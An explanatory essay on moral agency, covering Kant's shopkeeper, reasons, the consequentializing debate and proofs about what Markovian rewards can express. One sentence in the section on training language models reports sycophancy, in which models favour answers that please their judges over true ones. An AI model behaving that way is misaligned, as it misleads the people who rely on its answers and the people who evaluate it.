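# Whether moral agency requires intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactual reasoning

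## The question and the terms it uses

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) described a shopkeeper who never overcharges and sets one fixed price for everyone, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. He does this because it is good for business, since prudence alone keeps prices fair where there is plenty of trade. Kant concluded that the shopkeeper treats his customers honestly but does not act from honesty.

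A second shopkeeper across the street charges the same prices because she thinks overcharging a child would be unfair. Both children go home with the same change. Many people feel that the first shop is missing something, though it isn't if ethics is only a matter of good results. Philosophers have variously proposed that the missing element is the right intention, the right reason, a grasp of fairness as a norm, or the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise. Their dispute is about moral agency, the standing of a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. The dispute was originally about people, and now extends to machines whose behaviour can harm or help people.

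A quick reply to the puzzle is that the results are the same only in this town. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thought that self-interested conformity to duty is related to morality only by accident, since an agent who cared solely about his own happiness would have dropped the duty once it conflicted with that happiness. If the first shopkeeper moved to a resort where customers never return, he would charge the child more. So perhaps he falls short only because he would produce worse results in circumstances that haven't arisen. Or perhaps the way the second shopkeeper arrives at her price matters in itself, even if neither of them ever leaves town. Much of the argument about moral agency depends on which of these diagnoses is correct.

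### Rightness, credit and agency

People often treat three different questions as one: what makes an act right, what earns an agent praise or blame for it, and what makes something a moral agent. An intention or a reason can matter a great deal to one of these questions and hardly at all to another.

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill distinguished intention, which is what the agent wills to do, from motive, which is the feeling that makes him will it. He held that a man who saves someone from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. The Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies objected that a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him does not act rightly. Mill replied that the tyrant's intention also differs from the ordinary rescuer's, because his rescue is the first step of a different and far more atrocious act.

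Both shopkeepers intend to sell the child a loaf at the usual price, and only their motives differ, so by Mill's test both do right. A third shopkeeper might charge the child fairly today so that her parents will trust him with a large order next week, on which he plans to cheat them. His price today is just as fair, but charging it is the first step in a fraud, and on Mill's reasoning that changes what he is doing. Not every philosopher accepts that intentions bear on rightness even to this extent.

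Kant accepted that the first shopkeeper does what duty requires but denied that his act has moral worth, which is the credit an agent earns for a right act. Mill also thought that motive makes a great difference to how we judge the agent, especially when it reveals a settled character that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions. Both could therefore agree that the first shopkeeper did the right thing and that the second is the better person. But Mill would explain why the second is better by appealing to the results of what such a person tends to do, and Kant would not.

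Both shopkeepers clearly have moral agency. The first earns no moral credit for his prices, but he could act on considerations of fairness, and we would blame him if he cheated a child. A vending machine may also sell at fair prices, but nobody praises it, and if it keeps a child's coin, we complain to its owner. Failing to act for a moral reason on some occasion is therefore different from being unable to act for one. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) similarly distinguishes the capacity for moral agency from its exercise in particular cases.

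### Actions, agents and patients

A moral agent must first be an agent, which means something that performs actions. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, distinguishes actions from mere behaviour using the example of a man called John. When John drinks a glass of milk, he performs an action, which we explain by his fear that he is dehydrating and his belief that the milk will quench his thirst. When he blinks because sand has got into his eye, or falls because somebody shoves him, this is mere behaviour, because physical causes explain it and his beliefs play no part.

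What it takes to act is disputed. Semler notes that some minimal accounts of agency, based on goal-directed behaviour, count bacteria and simple computer systems as agents. Responsibility seems to require more. Toddlers act in more sophisticated ways than bacteria, but Semler does not count them as moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

On the standard definition, a moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and whom others can hold responsible for what it does. Brey divides this into three features: the being can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to meet moral standards; and it is accountable for its actions and their consequences.

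The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed the minimal definition, under which anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil may count as a moral agent, whatever its mental states. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) treat this as a stipulation that suits engineers, since even a rudimentary machine can harm or help people. They acknowledge the worry that it also covers low-level animals and agents nobody could hold responsible.

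Two people may therefore agree about every fact concerning a program and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. Even within the standard tradition, the phrase "moral agent" has several meanings. Semler finds philosophers using it for beings that have moral obligations, beings open to praise and blame, beings that handle moral matters competently and beings that govern themselves, and a being can have some of these properties without having others.

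A moral patient is a being to which others can owe moral consideration, usually because it can suffer. The toddler is a moral patient but not a moral agent, since we must not hurt her and we do not blame her for what she does. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people generally see systems such as ChatGPT in roughly the opposite way, as having a moderate degree of agency and next to no capacity for experience. This finding does not establish whether the systems actually have either.

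### Two kinds of reason

The word "reason" has two senses, which causes trouble throughout the subject. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. A motivating reason is the consideration on which an agent in fact acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If an honest Chancellor acts on that fact, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks. The normative reason for the tax is just as strong, but it played no part in her decision.

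Her case is like that of Kant's shopkeeper, except that she holds a higher office. Both shopkeepers have the same normative reason not to overcharge the child, who does not know the price and would lose money unfairly, but only one of them acts for that reason.

Normative reasons can conflict. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. Whether one ought to tell it depends on which reason outweighs the other, and a person who deliberates well decides on that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes normative reasons as having two roles: they determine what someone ought to do, and they are what someone should consider when working it out. A being could do what the balance of reasons supports by luck, while considering something else. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine an agent who gives money to Doctors Without Borders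 because most doctors have brown eyes. The facts still favour the donation, but the agent isn't making it because people are dying for lack of a doctor.

### Four proposed requirements

Each of the things said to be missing from results alone can now be stated as a claim.

The claim about intentions is that morality depends on what an agent aims at, as an end or as a means, and not only on what it causes or foresees. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices may foresee that her rival will go bankrupt, but one who sells at a loss to bankrupt him intends the bankruptcy.

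On the claim about reasons, a moral agent must recognise the considerations that bear on an act and respond to them by acting differently when they differ. The child's ignorance of prices is such a consideration, unlike the colour of her coat.

A norm is a standard by which conduct can be correct or mistaken, whereas a regularity is just a pattern in what happens. If a tide table wrongly predicts the tide, the table is mistaken, not the sea. The claim about norms is that a moral agent, unlike the sea, is answerable to a standard, so overcharging the child would be a mistake on the shopkeeper's part even if it fitted the rest of her behaviour.

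A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. To say that moral agency requires counterfactual reasoning is to say that a moral agent must be able to work out what would happen if it acted differently. On this view, a shopkeeper needs that ability to choose between two prices by considering how each would affect the child. This requirement is easy to confuse with a counterfactual about the agent, such as that the first shopkeeper would have cheated if cheating had paid. That can be true even if he has never thought about it.

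Any of these can be a claim about rightness, credit or agency, and it can be plausible about one but hopeless about another. It is hard to believe that an act is right only if the agent did it for the right reason, because the first shopkeeper's customers have no grounds for complaint. It is much easier to accept that credit depends on the agent's reason. For agency, the agent need only be able to act for the right reason, and the first shopkeeper is able to do so.

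### Causal models, rewards and training

A causal model makes some counterfactuals precise enough to calculate with. It consists of variables linked by equations, which can be used to compute what would follow if a variable took another value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. Suppose that someone has pressed the igniter and put the meat on. The remaining variables are the gas level, the flame and how well done the meat is. Each runs from 0 to 3, and simple equations link them.

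- Flame = Gas level
- Meat = Flame

If the gas level is set to 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out at 3, which is well done. To work out what would have happened if the flame had been low, one intervenes on the flame by replacing its equation with Flame = 1 and leaving everything else alone. The gas level is still 3, because it doesn't depend on the flame in this model. The meat equation still holds, so Meat = 1, which is rare. The counterfactual "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is therefore true in this model. Seeing a low flame, by contrast, would support the inference that somebody had turned down the gas. An intervention blocks that inference because it overrides the flame's usual cause.

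The two shopkeepers fit the same scheme. One variable records whether honesty is profitable, and another records whether the price is fair. His equation makes the price fair if honesty is profitable and unfair if it isn't, while hers makes it fair in either case. As long as honesty is profitable, both equations give the same price, so observing sales can't distinguish them. If the first variable is set to "no", his price becomes unfair and hers stays fair.

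Machines that learn from rewards raise a version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning, as Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, a system moves among states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, often taking into account the resulting state, and a policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state. During training, the system searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward is "expected" because the result of each action depends partly on chance.

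Suppose a program sets prices in a shop and its reward is profit. A fair sale earns 2. Overcharging earns 5, but the customer never returns. The program can tell locals from tourists but cannot tell a first visit from a last one, so it has to set a single price for each group. A local who would come three times brings in 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 at the fair price but only 5 at the high price. A tourist comes once and brings in 2 or 5. The best policy is therefore to charge locals fairly and overcharge tourists, which is roughly what the first shopkeeper does. If the engineers then subtract 4 from the reward for each overcharge, overcharging a tourist earns 1 while the fair price still earns 2, so the program charges everyone fairly. Its prices now match the second shopkeeper's, but this does not show whether it has acquired anything like her reason.

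A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained in two broad stages. In the first, it processes an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts it to give higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that actually comes next. Because people write a lot about right and wrong, the model learns how such writing usually continues. In the second stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In the terms used for the pricing program, the text so far is the state, the next word is the action, and the reward stands in for human approval.

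*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes sycophancy, in which models come to favour answers that appeal to the people judging them over true ones.

Researchers who study these systems describe the difference between the two shopkeepers as one between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance means producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. These definitions follow the UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication, which takes them from the philosopher Joshua May. *Discerning What Matters (2025)* supports a related contrast with an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody should call it mathematically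 competent.

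## Whether right and wrong can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes

The claim that ethics is only a matter of good results depends on what counts as a result. If the only results are what the two children receive, the two shops are equal. But a fuller description of what happened would include each shopkeeper's reason for charging a fair price. Someone who ranks whole situations, including those reasons, can put the second shop above the first. Much of what seemed to be missing from results can then be counted among them.

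Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarianism, its best-known version, ranks outcomes by how much happiness they contain. Consequentializing a rival theory means building a ranking of outcomes that, combined with the same rule, yields that theory's deontic verdicts, which are its judgments about which acts are right, wrong, permitted or required. Some philosophers think this can be done for every plausible theory. If they are right, people who believe that some acts are wrong however much good they do can accept consequentialism and reject only a particular ranking of outcomes.

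### Putting the promise into the outcome

Abe has promised to help a friend move house. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain sees nothing wrong with his staying at home if that would produce exactly as much happiness as helping. Most people think it would still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* traces the problem to utilitarians' tendency to think of an outcome as only what the act causes. It is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. The broken promise is then part of the outcome and can make it worse than the outcome of helping, even when the happiness is equal. On that ranking, Abe does wrong to stay at home.

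*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes James Dreier's general recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. A broken promise gets a moderate penalty if the theory says promises matter but other goods can outweigh them. If the theory forbids promise-breaking absolutely, Dreier gives the penalty lexical priority, meaning that no amount of any other good can make up for it.

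Now suppose Abe learns that if he keeps his promise, Bert and Carl will each break a similar one, and that he can prevent this only by breaking his own. People commonly think he should keep it. But if every broken promise makes the outcome worse by the same amount, two are worse than one, and the ranking requires Abe to break his. Treating each broken promise as worse doesn't change this, because Bert's and Carl's would count as worse too.

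The usual solution is to let the ranking differ from agent to agent, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, among others. A bystander ranks the world with one broken promise above the world with two. Abe ranks the world in which he keeps his promise and the others break theirs above the world in which he breaks his and they keep theirs. Bert and Carl give their own promises the same priority. Everyone follows the same rule, which is to bring about the outcome that ranks highest for oneself, and everyone reaches the verdict of ordinary morality.

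### Which theories fit a single ranking

Brown worked out how far moral theories can be rewritten as a single ranking of outcomes that everyone shares. He takes an outcome to be the entire possible world that would be actual if the agent performed the act, so an agent chooses from a menu of worlds, which Brown assumes to be finite. He treats a moral theory as a rule that picks out the permitted worlds for every agent and every menu. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permitted worlds on any menu are the ones ranked highest on that menu. A ranking is complete if, for any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good.

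This deliberately broad definition requires only that the right acts always be the ones with the best outcomes, whether or not the outcomes are what make them right. Even so, Brown proves that a theory satisfies it if and only if it meets three conditions.

- Agent neutrality: the theory permits the same worlds to every agent who faces the same menu.
- No moral dilemmas: the theory permits at least one world on every menu.
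- Dominance: if the theory permits one world and forbids another on some menu, it forbids the second on every menu that also contains the first.

The interesting half of the proof shows that the conditions are sufficient. We compare worlds in pairs and call *y* at least as good as *x* if the theory permits *y* when *x* is the only alternative. Because there are no dilemmas, the theory permits at least one world in each pair, so any two can be compared. But the comparisons might still not form a ranking, because *y* could be at least as good as *x*, and *z* at least as good as *y*, while *z* is worse than *x*.

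Suppose that happened, and consider a choice among all three worlds. The theory forbids *z* when the only alternative is *x*, so by dominance it forbids *z* in this choice. It must also forbid *y*. If it permitted *y* while forbidding *z*, dominance would make *z* forbidden in a choice between those two, and we assumed it wasn't. By the same reasoning, it must forbid *x*. Every option is then forbidden, which is a moral dilemma, and the second condition rules those out. So the comparisons form a ranking, and by agent neutrality the same ranking applies to everyone.

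Each condition excludes theories that people hold. Abe's promise conflicts with agent neutrality, and so does the example Brown takes from Robert Nozick, who treated rights as constraints that nobody may violate even to prevent more violations by others. If you and I both face a choice between a world in which I violate somebody's right and you don't, and one in which you do and I don't, I must choose the second and you must choose the first.

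Absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition. If breaking a promise is wrong in every possible situation, and Abe has carelessly promised two people to be in two different towns at noon, then whatever he does is wrong. A complete ranking can't make every option wrong, because any finite set of options includes at least one that no other option beats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one attempt to avoid this with a circular ranking, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that every option loses to another. Brown doesn't allow circular rankings. Dreier argues instead that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway. Brown agrees, and thinks it is a strength of consequentialism that it rules them out.

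Dominance is the least intuitive condition. Brown illustrates it with a satisficing theory, which asks people to do well enough instead of as well as possible. In his invented version, an act is right if the total well-being in its outcome is at least 0.8 times the total in every alternative. The table shows two menus that share the worlds A and B.

| World | Well-being | First menu (A, B, C) | Second menu (A, B, D) |
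|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | permitted | permitted |
| B | 80 | forbidden | permitted |
| C | 120 | permitted | not available |
| D | 60 | not available | forbidden |

On the first menu, the best world has 120, so the threshold is 0.8 × 120 = 96. A, with 100, is permitted and B, with 80, is forbidden. On the second menu, A is the best world, so the threshold drops to 0.8 × 100 = 80 and B is just permitted, though neither A nor B has changed. If B ranked below A, it would be forbidden on both menus, and if they ranked equally, B would be permitted whenever A was. No ranking gives both verdicts, because whether B is good enough depends on what else the agent could have done.

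A theory called self-other utilitarianism can't be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes for a similar reason. It is meant to permit sacrifices that ordinary utilitarianism forbids, such as giving your last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache when your own is severe. Under this theory, an act is right if it produces either the greatest total well-being or the greatest total for everyone except the agent. Suppose the possible outcomes for the agent and one other person are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with the agent's well-being listed first. When all three are available, (0, 1) is permitted because it gives the other person the most well-being possible, while (1, 0) is forbidden because it meets neither condition. If (1, 1) is no longer available, (1, 0) becomes permitted because it ties for the greatest total.

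The disagreement over whether self-other utilitarianism is consequentialist is only about how to define consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as a form of consequentialism that uses two rankings, while Brown excludes it because no single ranking can capture it.

### A ranking for each agent

An agent-relative ranking can tell Abe to prefer a world in which two other people break their promises to a world in which only he breaks his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for this preference, associated with Douglas Portmore, who has defended such rankings at length. Agents have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Abe should blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for letting two other people break theirs, so he has a reason to prefer the world in which he keeps it. Many people who reject consequentialism also accept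 this idea about responsibility, so it was not made up to save the ranking, as a critic might suspect.

Portmore also has an account of why rankings of outcomes should decide what is right. He holds that to act intentionally is to try to make the world go some way, even if only so that it contains the act itself. Reasons for acting would then naturally come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, attributes to him a version in which an act is permissible if no alternative has an outcome that the agent has better reason to prefer. These preferences needn't be impartial. Dreier points out that it seems perfectly fitting for each parent to care more about their own children's safety than about other children's.

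Agent-relative consequentialism can turn out to be wrong, which is a point in its favour. Suppose a mother ought to turn her daughter in to the police but ought, as a mother, to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. The agent-relative consequentialist has to give up one of those judgments. This conflict could not arise if the ranking were constructed merely to match verdicts about right and wrong.

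Brown objects that agent-relative rankings abandon the idea of maximising the good. He considers the reply that two runners in a race have the same goal in one sense, winning, although what counts as achieving it is different for each. Perhaps, in the same way, we all ought to maximise one thing, the good relative to the agent. Representing this would mean ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that "this world, for Abe" and "that world, for Bert" both have places in one ranking. But Abe only compares worlds from his own position. No one's choice depends on how a world for Abe compares with a world for Bert, so those comparisons can be rearranged without changing any verdict. So if one ranking fits the theory, many do, and Brown's definition requires exactly one.

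The objection is less damaging than it may seem, because Brown's proof uses agent neutrality only at the end, to extend one agent's ranking to everybody. A theory that meets the other two conditions still gives each agent a complete ranking of her own, and Abe's case can be rewritten using such a ranking. Brown says that under such theories each of us has a different thing to maximise, and whether they count as consequentialist depends partly on how the word is defined.

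This matters more to anyone who became a consequentialist because it seems strange to forbid people to make the world better, since Abe makes the world worse by the bystander's ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Schroeder presses this point by arguing that "better relative to Abe" is a theorist's notion that nobody grasps in advance. If so, the rule that one may always do what is best relative to oneself can hardly have the appeal of the original rule. Portmore tries to put the rule back into terms people understand by talking about what Abe has reason to prefer.

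### What matching verdicts would prove

If a theory's structure allows a ranking of outcomes to match its verdicts exactly, a simple procedure will always produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. One first finds out which acts the theory permits, then ranks their outcomes above those of the acts it forbids. The procedure cannot help anyone discover what is right, because one has to know the theory's verdicts before writing the ranking.

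A non-consequentialist theory can also be made to give consequentialist verdicts. If we combine the Kantian view that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity with the assumption that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness, we get a Kantian theory with all of utilitarianism's verdicts. One could do the same with the view that right acts are those that God wills. Sachs calls consequentialization a double-edged sword for a related reason. A non-consequentialist whose theory makes no claims about outcomes can adopt Portmore's ranking and agree that it is always permissible to bring about the top-ranked outcome, while still denying that this is what makes acts right.

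Dreier concludes that theories that agree on which acts are right are the same theory in two notations, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. S. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, thinks this is a mistake, because ethical theories are meant to explain why acts are right as well as to list the right ones. A consequentialist and a Kantian may approve of the same act, the consequentialist because it does the most good and the Kantian because it treats people as ends in themselves.

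Dreier replies that he suspects we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of an outcome worth choosing. If so, the two explanations don't conflict. Schroeder responds with a theory that Nozick sketched, on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can be weighed against another's loss, whereas the ban on sacrificing people only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who holds this theory therefore has good reason to say that two different things contribute to what is worth choosing, and that only one of them is the goodness of outcomes.

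Schroeder also shows that Portmore's and Dreier's views are incompatible, though many people treat the two as allies. Portmore's case depends on the appeal of the idea that one may always do what is best. If "best" just means "most worth choosing", as Dreier suggests, that idea is a tautology and has no such appeal. And a theory's consequentialist counterpart can't be more appealing than the theory itself if the two are really the same theory.

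Schroeder notes that a non-consequentialist may also reasonably find the matching ranking harder to believe than the original theory. If the theory forbids me to lie now even to prevent many later lies, then in the matching ranking my lie today must be far worse than your lie, and far worse than the same lie told by me next week. If the ban is absolute, my lie today must be infinitely worse.

Some philosophers consequentialize for purely practical reasons. Seth Lazar, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants to apply decision theory, which requires a ranking, to a non-consequentialist ethics to work out what to do when the facts are uncertain. According to Schroeder, three others who work this way, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, concede that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications a Kantian or a follower of Aristotle would give. That may be acceptable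 to someone who wants to build a machine that does what a Kantian would do, but it is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know what being a Kantian consists in.

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley denies that the verdicts match for two of the most familiar ethical theories, Aristotle's and Kant's. The argument so far has assumed that they do. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his cup of coffee. The gangster has decisive reasons to pay, but they aren't the reasons he pays. Aristotle distinguished a just act, which is the sort of thing a just person would do, from acting justly, which requires knowing what one is doing, choosing it for its own sake and doing it from a settled character. The gangster performs a just act but doesn't act justly. In Hurley's reading of Kant, the self-interested shopkeeper similarly charges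 prices that accord with duty but doesn't act as duty requires, because duty requires acting out of respect for the moral law.

Hurley compares these judgments with our judgments about beliefs. A belief can be true by luck, but a person who holds it on bad grounds doesn't know that it's true, and we expect those grounds to lead him into other errors. The gangster's reasons will likewise lead him to act wrongly in other situations. He'll steal the money for the coffee if he is short, walk out without paying if he learns that the camera is broken, and keep the extra if the barista gives him too much change.

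This leaves the consequentializer with two options. If he leaves the agent's reasons out of the outcome, his ranking reproduces the verdict that the gangster's payment was right, but not the verdict that the gangster failed to act justly. If he includes the reasons, so that the best outcome is one in which somebody pays for coffee out of justice, the ranking reproduces both verdicts. But to write that ranking he has to build in the whole of Aristotle's theory, including its account of which reasons are the right ones. Hurley concludes that only the first ranking is a substantive form of consequentialism, and it doesn't match Aristotle's verdicts.

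The first half of this argument depends on treating "he did not act justly" as a verdict on the act. It could instead be a judgment about the agent, concerning the credit he deserves and not whether the act was right. T. M. Scanlon takes roughly that view of acting wrongly, as Hurley acknowledges, and Kant's interpreters disagree about whether his duties include a requirement on motive. If the judgment is about credit, Portmore's ranking may well capture everything Kant thought about rightness, but it would still leave out what the first shopkeeper lacks, which Kant regarded as central.

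The second half matters more to the question of whether results are enough, though it seems only to restate a fact about broad outcomes. If an outcome includes the agent's reasons, the second shop has better results than the first, because "results" now includes the reasons that were supposed to be missing. Outcomes can include intentions too, so a ranking could also distinguish harm an agent aims at from harm she merely foresees.

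### The same question about rewards

Engineers who train systems by reward have their own version of consequentializing, under tighter rules, because they must attach a number to each step. A common assumption in the field, the reward hypothesis, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the system receives over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines how much such rewards can express. The rewards it studies are scalar, meaning that each is one number, and Markovian, meaning that each depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier events.

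Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that an engineer who wants only a particular policy can always find a reward that makes it optimal, provided that the policy is deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state) and stationary (it doesn't change over time). The engineer can give the system a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. This is the Footian Procedure again, and it has the same drawback, since the engineer must already know the right action in every state. Abel and colleagues add the qualification that no reward can make one policy better than another if the two differ only in a state that the system never reaches.

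Cases are harder when several ways of behaving are acceptable. One of the paper's examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a shop owner wants exactly one of two regular customers to get a discount each day, and doesn't mind which. Ann comes in the morning and Ben in the afternoon. The pricing program can tell who is at the counter but has no record of what it did earlier.

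Let *a* be the extra reward for giving Ann a discount and *b* the extra reward for giving Ben one. Giving it only to Ann has to beat giving it to nobody, so *a* must be greater than 0. Giving it only to Ben has to beat giving it to both, so *b* must be greater than *a* + *b*, and *a* must therefore be less than 0. No number is both, so no reward of this kind can express the owner's wish, even though the wish is easy to state.

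Abel and colleagues prove that such failures occur for three sorts of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of events that might result. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. They prove only that some tasks of each sort are inexpressible, so they also ran an experiment to see how common the problem is. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of a range of small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward would fit. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that fit. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the smaller the share of sets that a reward could express. They also found an efficient method that either produces a suitable reward for a given task or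 establishes that none exists.

Skalse and Abate concentrate on complete orderings of policies because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy. A reward that correctly identifies only the best policy may badly misrank the policies that training produces. They ask when a single reward can replace several, such as one for each person the system's behaviour affects.

Their central theorem concerns two people, whose welfare is represented by rewards R₁ and R₂, and an ordering of policies that depends only on the expected total each person gets. If any scalar, Markovian reward expresses that ordering, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, with fixed weights, also expresses it. The theorem holds for any finite number of rewards. It extends the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members'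 preferences.

Weighted sums are bad at fairness. Consider four policies, and suppose we want the one that gives both people 5 to come first.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Worse-off person | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Favours the first | 9 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Favours the second | 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Poor for both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No pair of weights, equal or unequal, puts the even policy first. If the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to W, the even policy scores 5W, and the two lopsided policies score 9w₁ + 2w₂ and 2w₁ + 9w₂, which average 5.5W. To beat both lopsided policies, the even policy must beat their average, so 5W must be greater than 5.5W, which is true only if W is negative. But the even policy must also beat the poor one, which scores W, and 5W is greater than W only if W is positive.

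A rule that ranks policies by how the worse-off person fares puts the even policy first, as the fourth column shows. Skalse and Abate prove that for several rules, including this one, no scalar, Markovian reward exists outside special cases. An engineer who knew the even policy in advance could still put it first by rewarding its actions one by one, as above. But the reward would rank the remaining policies by how often they copied the even policy's actions, not by how the two people fared.

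### Priorities, constraints and what the agent could have done

Dreier's lexical priority is also a problem for rewards. Suppose a program should first minimise expected harm and consider profit only to break ties. A ranking can express this rule, so the rule passes Brown's test, but a weighted sum can't express it because it trades harm against profit at a fixed rate. If a unit of harm counts 1,000 times as much as a unit of profit, a one-in-a-million chance of a unit of harm lowers the sum by 0.001, and one extra unit of profit more than makes up for that. With a larger weight on harm, the extra profit still outweighs the risk if the probability is small enough. Skalse and Abate prove that no other scalar, Markovian reward can express the rule either, unless the two goals never really compete or are exact opposites.

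There is a different reason that constraints can't be rewritten this way. A shop might want its program to maximise profit as long as its expected honesty score stays above some threshold. The shop then cares only about honesty below the threshold and only about profit above it. A weighted sum trades honesty against profit at the same rate everywhere, so it either makes the program give up profit for extra honesty above the threshold or lets it give up honesty for profit below it.

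Caution about risk is also hard to express. Many people would prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second averages 5.5. Economists represent this attitude by shrinking large totals more than small ones, so that 11 counts as less than twice as good as 5.5. Skalse and Abate show that no Markovian reward can reproduce these shrunken totals for every possible sequence of events, at least when rewards lose no more than half their weight with each step into the future. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much one has already won, which a Markovian reward does not take into account.

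Skalse and Abate call their last and most unusual class of tasks modal, a term philosophers use for facts about what is possible or necessary, as opposed to what actually happens. One example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A robot can obey it without ever going back. It disobeys if it does something that makes going back impossible, even if it never tries to go back.

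A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. Suppose a robot goes through a door that opens from both sides in one building but locks behind it in another. The state and the action may be identical, but the instruction to keep a way back permits the step in the first building and forbids it in the second. An engineer who knows one building completely can write an ordinary reward that ranks policies correctly there, by listing every state from which there is a way back. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in all environments, except where the modal part makes no difference.

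This failure is weaker than the others because the reward exists in each case. Skalse and Abate object that finding it takes knowledge the engineer usually lacks, since the purpose of learning by trial and error is to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Their objection is still reasonable, because people who want machines to avoid irreversible side effects care about what remains possible, and they can't inspect the whole environment beforehand.

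Satisficing failed Brown's test for a related reason. World B was good enough or not depending on whether a world with 120 was available, just as the robot's step is acceptable or not depending on whether there is a way back. Both verdicts depend on what else could have happened, so a value based only on what does happen can't capture them. Much of ordinary morality has this form. We blame a man for not pulling a child out of a pond only if he could have reached her, and judgments about harm often depend on what would have happened otherwise.

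### Richer objectives and the reward hypothesis

These theorems all concern rewards that are both scalar and Markovian, and engineers can drop either restriction. The shop program could serve Ann and Ben properly if its state recorded whether Ann had received her discount. Skalse and Abate cite work on "reward machines", which add a small memory of this kind to the reward. They also cite existing methods for training systems on lexical priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks, and they sketch more general methods. So the theorems rule out one popular way of training a machine to respect a constraint, but not every way.

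Defenders of the reward hypothesis can also ask whether the inexpressible preferences are reasonable. Skalse and Abate describe work by Michael Bowling and others (2022) on the exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express a goal. That work starts from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which specify when someone's choices between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of some number, and adds an axiom for events that unfold over time. A defender can then argue that any goal violating these axioms is confused, and that being unable to express it is not a flaw in rewards.

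This is a good reply for lexical priority. One axiom, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a large profit with no harm, B a small profit with no harm and C a serious injury. Under the lexical rule, any chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B and the axiom fails. But a program that followed this rule could never sell a loaf of bread if refusing made an injury even slightly less likely, and there is always some chance that a customer will choke. Most people who say that safety comes first don't want a program like that, and hardly anyone else does.

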